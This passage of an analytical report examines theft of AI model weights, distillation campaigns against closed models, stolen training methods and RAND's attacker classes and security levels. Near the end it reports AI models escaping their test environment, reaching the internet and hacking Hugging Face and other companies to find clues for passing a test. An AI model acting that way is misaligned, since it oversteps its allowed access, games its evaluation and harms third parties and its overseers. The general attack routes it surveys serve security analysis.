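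Tests by outsiders have had less impressive results. METR had six AI models try to shorten the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. The task was hard, because people had already made the training 33 times faster and needed about 16 hours of work for each further one percent. Agents might do better on problems that fewer people have worked on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's claims about models up to Claude Opus 4.6, cautions that staff surveys are hard to calibrate. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automates it.

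Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, try to combine such figures. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model, better methods produce more capable models, which make research more productive, which leads to better methods. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

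**return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1**

They set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last quantity at about 6.5, because a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch index when its compute or training efficiency grows 2.7-fold. One extra index point would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

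They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, and models have gained 16 points in the meantime, each point has added about 9%. The calculation is rough, partly because the fourfold gain is for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. They also think the gain per point is rising. In a research note (METR, 2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

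### What the estimates imply for the follower

A theft could help the follower a good deal even if the gain per point stays below 15%. Suppose that half of its 10 points a year come from better methods and the other half from more compute. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) assume an even split of this kind in *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years of AI. If each of the seven stolen points makes the follower's research 9% more productive, and its methods improve correspondingly faster, its pace becomes:

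**5 + 5 × 1.09⁷ ≈ 14 points a year**

That would just keep up with the leader. If AI has only doubled the productivity of Anthropic's engineers, the same calculation gives a pace of about 11.8, and the 7-point gap returns in a little over three years.

Both results are probably too favourable to the follower. In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, a single increase in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily, because new ideas get harder to find. The follower would keep its new pace only if its research effort kept growing as fast as the leader's, or if the gain per index point rose above the threshold. Above the threshold, a follower that had caught up with the leader would have a good chance of staying level, but one that was still behind could fall further behind at an increasing rate.

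A shortage of chips could also hold the follower back, though it might have enough to run the agents. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, which would take about 3,000 chips if each chip runs ten copies, as assumed earlier. Getting enough chips for experiments would be harder. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of compute for experiments among the main reasons to doubt that AI progress will accelerate by itself. OpenAI also expects that compute could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security.

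### The theft of "Agent-2"

*AI 2027* (April 2025) contains a detailed story of such a theft, which Kokotajlo and colleagues based on forecasts and about 25 tabletop exercises. It is best read as a thought experiment, since they chose the numbers that determine how much the theft achieves.

The story follows an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and Chinese intelligence is planning to steal OpenBrain's weights. It thinks it may succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. The spies could steal Agent-1 now, which makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster, or wait for something better and risk finding the company too well protected. Banerjee also thinks thieves might get only one chance, but says he wouldn't be surprised if they got many.

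In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's research on better methods. OpenBrain keeps the model for internal use, and the US government starts adding security requirements. China steals the weights in February. The thieves use an insider's login to copy about 4% of a three-terabyte file from each of roughly 25 servers, and they finish in under two hours. An AI system monitoring the network detects the transfer too late. Russia also tries to steal the model but waits too long and fails.

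The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By August, DeepCent has trained Agent-2 further and deployed it, and is only two months behind OpenBrain. The stolen weights are only part of the reason, because a spy has also passed on the design of the next model. Yet DeepCent is advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. China as a whole has 10% of the world's AI compute in the story, while OpenBrain alone has 20%. AI now makes research ten times faster in China and 25 times faster in America, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the gap to widen again. So even in a story where AI speeds up research this much, a single theft doesn't keep the follower level with the leader.

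Kokotajlo and colleagues have since qualified the dates. In July 2025 they made their median forecast for a "superhuman coder" a year and a half later. This is an AI that could do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply, and in the story it arrives in March 2027. In November they added that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later. They did not revise the reasoning behind the theft in either note, and Agent-2 is stolen again in another AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* If models that triple the pace of research take longer to arrive, developers will have more time to secure them.

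## Theft compared with distillation, stolen methods and open models

A developer that has fallen behind can narrow the gap without stealing weights. It could use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. It could also download open weights, or obtain a rival's algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make training or running models more effective. It could get these insights by hacking, hiring or listening. All of these options may be easier than breaking into a well-guarded company, but none of them yields the rival's finished model.

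| Route | What the follower gets | Compute still needed | Access needed | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing weights | The complete model, released or not | Enough to run it | Entry to systems that hold the file | Fair, because the file is large |
| Distillation | Some abilities of a released model | A base model, further training, then inference | Customer accounts | High for large campaigns, but often late |
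| Stealing methods | Better ways to build models | Experiments, a full training run, then inference | An informed person, a document or a screen | Low |
| Open weights | A complete but usually weaker model | Enough to run it | A download | Irrelevant, because downloading is allowed |

The last column is a rough judgement, because attempts that nobody noticed don't appear in any record.

### How distillation works

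To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, records the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In the strict sense of the term, the student learns from the probabilities that the original model assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text, which contains less information, but a thief with the weights could also calculate the probabilities.

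*Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, 2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four ways a developer can use a rival's model to train its own. The rival's model can write new training examples, spell out its reasoning for the student model to imitate, or clean existing training data by picking out errors and duplicates. It can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which is most useful for tasks with no simple right answer, such as moving a whole codebase to another programming language.

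The rules of thumb for compute show why this is cheap. Suppose a follower collects 100 billion tokens of answers from a model with 100 billion active parameters. Generating them takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/25,000 of the estimate for Grok 4's training run, and the model's owner supplies that compute. Training a student of the same size on the answers takes:

**6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²² FLOP**

At the training speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips could do this in under two days. But the student has to be a capable model already, so the follower must either pre-train one or start from open weights. DeepSeek started from open weights when it used R1 to teach smaller models, some of which were versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

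### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

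The campaigns had different aims. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces training data for a reasoning model. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence using IP addresses and request metadata, and that it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It did not publish the underlying records.

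Two other American companies reported similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract its model's reasoning, but did not name who was responsible.

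CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges with Claude came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. A third of this would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers thought to have gone into DeepSeek's R1. That is about one order of magnitude, though CNAS argues that even a third would exceed the R1 figure "by orders of magnitude". The companies' shares were far from equal, and if DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it obtained only about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens from Claude. That could still be useful, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1.

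In September 2026 three American security agencies made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its open model Kimi K3. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy, not just a supplement to their own work.

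The figures they give don't establish that. They total billions of tokens, whereas developers pre-train on trillions. However, a token of expert reasoning is probably worth much more than one of ordinary web text. Some details of the advisory are also odd. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

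China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless the next day. Its statement, translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), contains more defence of distillation than denial that it happened. The ministry describes the practice as normal and neutral, and accuses Washington of a double standard because American companies distil Chinese models too. Those models are open, however, while the American companies forbid the kind of distillation at issue. The ministry responds that some American companies abuse their market position by imposing unfair terms, including restrictions on where customers may be.

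The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, according to its story in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. Anthropic has described how it traced the requests, so it is too strong to say that the whole case lacks evidence, but outsiders can't check either set of claims.

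### Why distillation is hard to stop

To detect distillation, a developer can look for accounts that run day and night, many accounts that behave alike, or thousands of variations on one prompt. This works to some extent. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But by the time Anthropic disclosed the campaign, it had produced millions of answers, which a developer cannot take back.

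Resellers make distillation harder to detect. A distiller can spread its requests over OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, so each company sees only a fraction of them. CNAS points out that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts and answers with the model's developer. American companies are also unsure how much they may tell one another under competition and privacy law. CNAS wants the government to clarify this and the companies to pool warning signs without sharing the text of prompts.

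Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies recommend measures more aggressive than banning accounts, such as limiting the depth of the model's reasoning, varying its style and quietly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model. These measures would make the collected answers less useful for training, but they would also give worse service to any customer the developer wrongly suspected. The agencies say some distillers already test answers for signs of tampering.

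Just Security regards such defences as triage and wants the government to impose sanctions, starting with the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. CNAS would add resellers to the list, but notes that this may not stop American companies from giving them access to models, because the Commerce Department doesn't treat access over the internet as a controlled export. So CNAS also wants the president to declare a national emergency, which would allow him to prohibit such access.

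### Stealing the methods

A stolen method can be much smaller than a file of weights. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give the example of attention, an idea that someone could have leaked in an overheard phone call. Other methods take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, so they are harder to steal.

The study draws on the views of 20 experts and lists 44 "attack vectors", or ways of getting at a company's methods, from unpatched software to bribery and wiretaps. Most also apply to weights. Six are specific to methods:

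- recruiting or questioning former employees
- drawing information out of people in conversation
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned

The experts worried most about people. They thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

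Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection, each matched to a class of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting disks and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the third level, a company formally classifies its research, monitors employees for signs of theft and bans personal devices from AI research. The fourth adds shielded rooms, limits on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships. The fifth forbids remote work on protected methods and may require researchers to live on site. The experts mostly agreed that the upper levels would be effective and costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the loss of productivity.

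Weights are easier to isolate than methods because a company can keep weights on a few servers, whereas researchers carry methods in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds from then on. But the thief needs chips, data and engineers to use the method, and a criminal group without them could only sell it.

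Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that protecting methods was then more urgent than protecting weights. He thought China would gain little from GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them, but that stealing the methods for coming models would help China as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He expected American companies to leak crucial breakthroughs to China within one to two years.

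The tenfold figure depends on how far behind the thief is. Aschenbrenner assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. It takes two years of such progress to reach a factor of ten. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at about seven months. If the lag in methods is the same, stealing them would be worth:

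**10^(0.5 × 7/12) ≈ 2 times as much compute**

That would still be a large gain for a company short of chips. The real figure could be higher, because distillation may make the lag in methods look smaller than it is and a single breakthrough can bring a larger gain than the trend implies.

Methods also spread without theft. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI mentions this case and that of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Knowing that an approach works may be enough to set competitors on the right path, so the quick response to o1 doesn't necessarily mean that the leak Aschenbrenner predicted took place.

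### How far open models trail

Epoch AI finds that the best open models have stayed a roughly constant distance behind the frontier on its capabilities index. The seven-month average lag for Chinese models is a reasonable guide to that distance because Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, though the two groups aren't identical. If the frontier moves 14 points a year, as in the earlier example, seven months amounts to about 8 points, and Banerjee's guess of a couple of months amounts to 2 or 3 points. The true distance is greater because these comparisons leave out models that closed developers have finished but not released.

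The lag could grow if companies stop publishing their weights. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to release its next generation of models as closed, with open versions to follow eventually. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is also moving toward closed models. Baidu, another Chinese company, moved toward open models after R1 came out.

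Stolen weights could also become more valuable if American companies get better at blocking distillation, because the next open models would be further behind closed ones. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, the best-known open model got some of its ability from a closed one. Anyone who downloads K3 then benefits from that distillation, and can distil K3 in turn.

### Whether cheaper routes make theft unnecessary

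A sceptic could conclude that guarding weights is pointless if a determined rival can get most of what it wants in other ways. How much it can get depends largely on how short of compute it is. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and asks which methods of catching up would help poorer companies more than richer ones.

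Inventing better methods probably wouldn't make up for a shortage of compute, because finding and testing them takes compute. Copying methods wouldn't help much either, since rich companies also copy from poor ones, especially when the poor ones publish their work. Distillation is the most promising of the three. The R1 experiment gives some idea of how much ability a student model can gain from it. The scores below are for competition mathematics (AIME), a broader mathematics test (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

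| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scores about nine-tenths as high as its teacher on AIME, and the smallest barely a third as high. Even the smallest does well on MATH, so the result depends heavily on the choice of test. Epoch AI also looks at Olmo 3, an open model developed partly through distillation. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation can't account for all of that gain.

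From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach broadly similar abilities by several times, but less than tenfold. If the saving were fourfold, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would in effect have two-fifths as much as its rival. If it stole the weights instead, it would have the rival's model without doing any training.

The R1 results probably overstate what a company can gain by distilling a closed model. DeepSeek could train on its own model's complete reasoning, but many American developers hide their models' reasoning, so distillers have to trick the model into revealing it or have the model make up a plausible version afterwards. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar work. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model probably needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning,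 which takes more compute.

The claim that distillation transfers only part of a model's abilities has fair support, but nobody has measured how large that part is for a Chinese frontier model. CNAS explains that measuring it would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which could be because coding and science are easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about them. American officials speak with more confidence than this evidence allows. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distillers can't reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

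A rival can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can query. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, but it could not have started before the release. The protection lasts only while the model stays private. Even before release, some of the model's abilities may get out if the developer distils it into a smaller model for customers and a rival then distils that one. Still, a few months' exclusive use could matter a great deal if the model speeds up AI research.

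The sceptic is therefore mostly right about a model that has been on sale for some time and has a close open equivalent. But the distillation campaigns don't show that rivals have lost interest in stealing weights, because rivals may be distilling only because the weights were too hard to get.

Aschenbrenner's case for protecting methods is also consistent with protecting weights. He worried most about the theft of a future model able to do AI research by itself, which no method or set of answers could quickly replace. He also thought the necessary defences would take years to build, so a company that waited until it had such a model would be too late.

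## Who could steal weights and what the security levels mean

How strong a developer's defences must be depends on who is trying to steal the weights. Defences that stop a hobbyist with a downloaded hacking tool may hardly slow down a foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), provides a widely used vocabulary for this problem. It sorts attackers into five classes and matches each class with a level of protection. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and senior people at frontier AI companies.

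### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They describe operations rather than organisations, so one state may run operations in several classes.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist's attempt |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A lone hacker looking for easy targets |
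| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | An attack by a criminal group or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | An intelligence agency's ordinary work |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | A top priority of one of the most capable states |

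Each budget covers a single operation and excludes what the attacker has already built. A state with a stock of hacking tools pays much less for one more operation than a newcomer would, so the budgets understate its advantage. OC4 and OC5 attackers can also intercept communications and rely on their government for legal protection. Nevo and colleagues think the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

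Insiders are an awkward fit for OC3, which also covers criminal groups. A senior researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal group but already has access to the company's systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ.

An OC4 operation costs at most 1.5% of the $690 million estimated earlier for a training run the size of Grok 4's. An OC5 operation could cost more than the run. A state might still pay for one, since it may be short of chips rather than money. But an operation that takes years has to begin before the target model exists. The state would have to get into a company's systems, stay hidden and wait for a model worth taking, much as Chinese intelligence waits for Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.

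### Nine categories of attack

RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. Four categories involve software and passwords. An attacker can run unauthorised code by exploiting a flaw in a program, steal someone's login, defeat the system that checks logins, or bypass it altogether, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. A fifth category is specific to AI and includes tampering with the software developers use to build models, as well as distillation, because RAND counts imitating a model as well as copying it. The other four are wiretaps and other ways of reaching isolated data, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means using people through bribery, extortion or planted job applicants.

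The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tricking employees into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job applicant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a machine cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
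| Seizing the site by military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These scores assume the victim is an average technology company with only basic security. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if getting the whole file would take several more steps. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean an attacker would probably steal the weights of a well-defended company.

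The experts agreed fairly well about what amateurs and criminals can do, and much less about states. RAND gives inconsistent counts of the attacks that only states can carry out, with eight in its main text, about a dozen in its summary and at least nine in its scores. Insiders, whom the experts generally considered a serious risk, were one of the few subjects they agreed on.

### What a security level claims

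Each security level, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the attacker class with the same number. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart criminal groups and insiders. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND also lists the measures that its experts considered the minimum for each level. A company can meet much of SL1 by using modern cloud services and simple precautions such as two-step logins. SL2 mostly involves applying good industry practice everywhere. SL3 reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. SL4 builds the most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software alone. SL5 cuts the weights off from outside networks except when the model is serving customers. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to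 four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

A company could adopt every measure RAND lists for a security level and still fall short of that level, because an attacker may need only one overlooked route. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it doesn't decide which models need which level. RAND also mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. A state willing to use its powers against a company on its own soil would be harder to resist.

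RAND doesn't put a number on "likely". Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, proposes one. He places a company at a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. Six such attempts fit into a year. If their results were independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

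**1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%**

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and defenders learn from the attempts they detect. But the calculation shows that a company can meet a demanding definition of security and still face a considerable risk from a persistent attacker.

### A bribed engineer

Suppose an engineer who keeps a frontier model running for customers agrees to copy its weights for $200,000. That is 20 times the budget of an OC2 operation but well within the budget of a criminal group at OC3.

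At SL1, the company restricts access to the file and logs who opens it. Neither measure stops the engineer, whose job requires access. The log may help the police, but only after the buyer has the weights.

At SL2, the company keeps weights only on its servers and tracks copies across its network. An engineer trying to steal them would break the rules by keeping a copy on a laptop, and would have to get terabytes of data past the monitoring. That leaves much more evidence, and someone might notice in time. But RAND doesn't include insiders in the threats SL2 is meant to stop, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

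SL3 is the first level meant to stop an engineer who has been bribed to steal the weights. Staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, sensitive actions may need a second person's approval, and the company monitors employees for unusual behaviour. The buyer may also have to bribe a colleague or find a flaw in the software. A criminal group might afford both, but each new person it approaches could report it.

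Besides paying the engineer, an intelligence service could provide a hacking tool that the company has never seen, or threaten a colleague who refused to help. At SL4, the company therefore uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. A low enough limit would make copying the weights take months. The company also bans personal devices near the machines and occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

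At OC5, the state may have sent the engineer to apply for the job. SL5 requires everyone with physical access to be supervised, and its rules on moving data should stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. The state would have to recruit the supervisors too, or tamper with the equipment before it reached the company.

The number of employees with access matters at every level. Some of RAND's experts insisted on reducing it to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees of a leading American AI start-up could work with its weights in late 2024. He also assumes, based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project, that roughly 0.5% of the people with access to such a company's research secrets were passing them to China. If the same rate applied to weights, a company with 1,000 people with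 access would have five spies among them on average, and a company with 30 would have about a 14% chance of having any. The rate is little more than a guess, but cutting the number of people with access would lower the risk whatever the exact rate.

### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by international experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The best-known security cases of 2026 don't include one either.

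RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In March 2023 Meta was sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers when someone put the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both companies had given the files to outsiders, so nobody had to break in. The cases show that a company can lose control of weights through people it trusts, but they reveal little about how well its own servers would resist an attack.

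The nearest case to an insider theft of model weights concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, which described Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The reported charges don't mention weights. The files he uploaded could help a company build the machines to train a model, but they wouldn't give it a trained model.

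While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company said it had experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's identity card to make it seem that Ding was at the office while he was in China. Ding was still employed at Google in December 2023, seven months after the uploads ended, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. Because his job gave him access to the files and he had somewhere to put them, he needed no special hacking skill.

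A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the uploads, that they would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the remaining counts, above the usual range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese organisations linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

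Outsiders have also got into AI companies' other systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email, and RAND cites a 2022 theft of Microsoft source code by the hacking group Lapsus$. Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, a closed model, but obtained only its answers. None of this proves that these intruders could have taken weights, which a careful company guards more closely than email.

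### Why a clean record proves little

A state that stole weights would have good reasons to hide the theft, and a victim that discovered it might too. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

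A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone starts out thinking it as likely as not that a state has stolen a frontier model. If such thefts became public only 20% of the time, the absence of any known case should lower that estimate to:

**(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%**

If they became public 80% of the time, the estimate would fall to 17%. Nobody knows the true rate. In a poll that Dean cites, ten participants gave an average 47% chance that the US government would learn within a month that a state had stolen weights. The public might learn of the theft much later or never.

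The lack of known thefts is reasonable evidence that criminal groups haven't often stolen frontier weights, because a gang would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and either would make the theft harder to keep secret. It is poor evidence about whether intelligence agencies have stolen them.

### What security professionals expect

Dean drew on two anonymous polls of attendees at AI security sessions. In November 2024, 27 people at a workshop in Berkeley, California, responded to three statements.

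| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will reach SL5 unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, reaching SL5 would take less than six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

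The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed with the first statement, not the probability of theft. Those who agreed thought theft was more likely than not, and some may have thought it almost certain. The 27 respondents weren't a random sample of security professionals, and people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. Even with a random sample of that size, the share of the whole profession that agreed could have been anywhere from about 59% to 89%.

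The ten people in the January 2025 poll gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 leading AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government tried to avoid it. They gave a 32% chance for a similar Chinese project. The American figure implies that about one researcher in 280 would be compromised, which is close to the rate Dean assumes. Dean used the same poll to adjust his own estimates, so the agreement isn't independent support.

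Both polls predate the models that have since shown how well AI can attack networks.

### AI as a help to attackers

The attacker classes are defined by people, time and money, and AI could change how much an attacker can do with each. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) pointed to a case in which someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. RAND's experts had scored the ability to find and use such flaws at 1 for amateurs and 2 for a lone professional. Those scores are out of date if a model can do much of that work.

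No human attacker directed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could combine several security flaws in one attack. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that the models found a flaw that let them out of their closed test environment and onto the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold clues to passing the test. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

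The Hugging Face case shows that current models can carry out several stages of an attack on a real company. It doesn't show that a model could steal closely guarded weights, since the models in that case had a different aim. It also suggests that the thief could be a model already running inside the developer's network. Thiergart argues that companies should treat their models as a new kind of insider threat.

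On a rough calculation, AI might give a lone hacker with OC2's budget of $10,000 about as much labour as an OC3 criminal group. Ten people working for four months, a typical OC3 operation, put in about 6,400 hours. At the earlier assumptions of $2 per chip-hour and ten copies per chip, $10,000 buys 50,000 hours of a model's time, which would roughly match the group's labour even if each hour were worth only an eighth of a professional's. The hacker would need a capable model that didn't refuse to help, though, and long hacking tasks would probably reduce the number of copies per chip. Extra hours also wouldn't help if the model lacked the skill for a crucial step.

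AI also helps with some attacks more than others. It can look for software flaws and write convincing messages to employees, but it can't hand over a bribe in person or intercept a shipment of chips. A hacker with a good model would therefore resemble a criminal group or an intelligence agency only in some respects. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos for that purpose. Companies that repair their software slowly will benefit least. For now it seems safer to treat RAND's classes as a description of 2024 and to assume that weaker attackers have since become more capable.

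### Whether weights in daily use can withstand a top-priority attack

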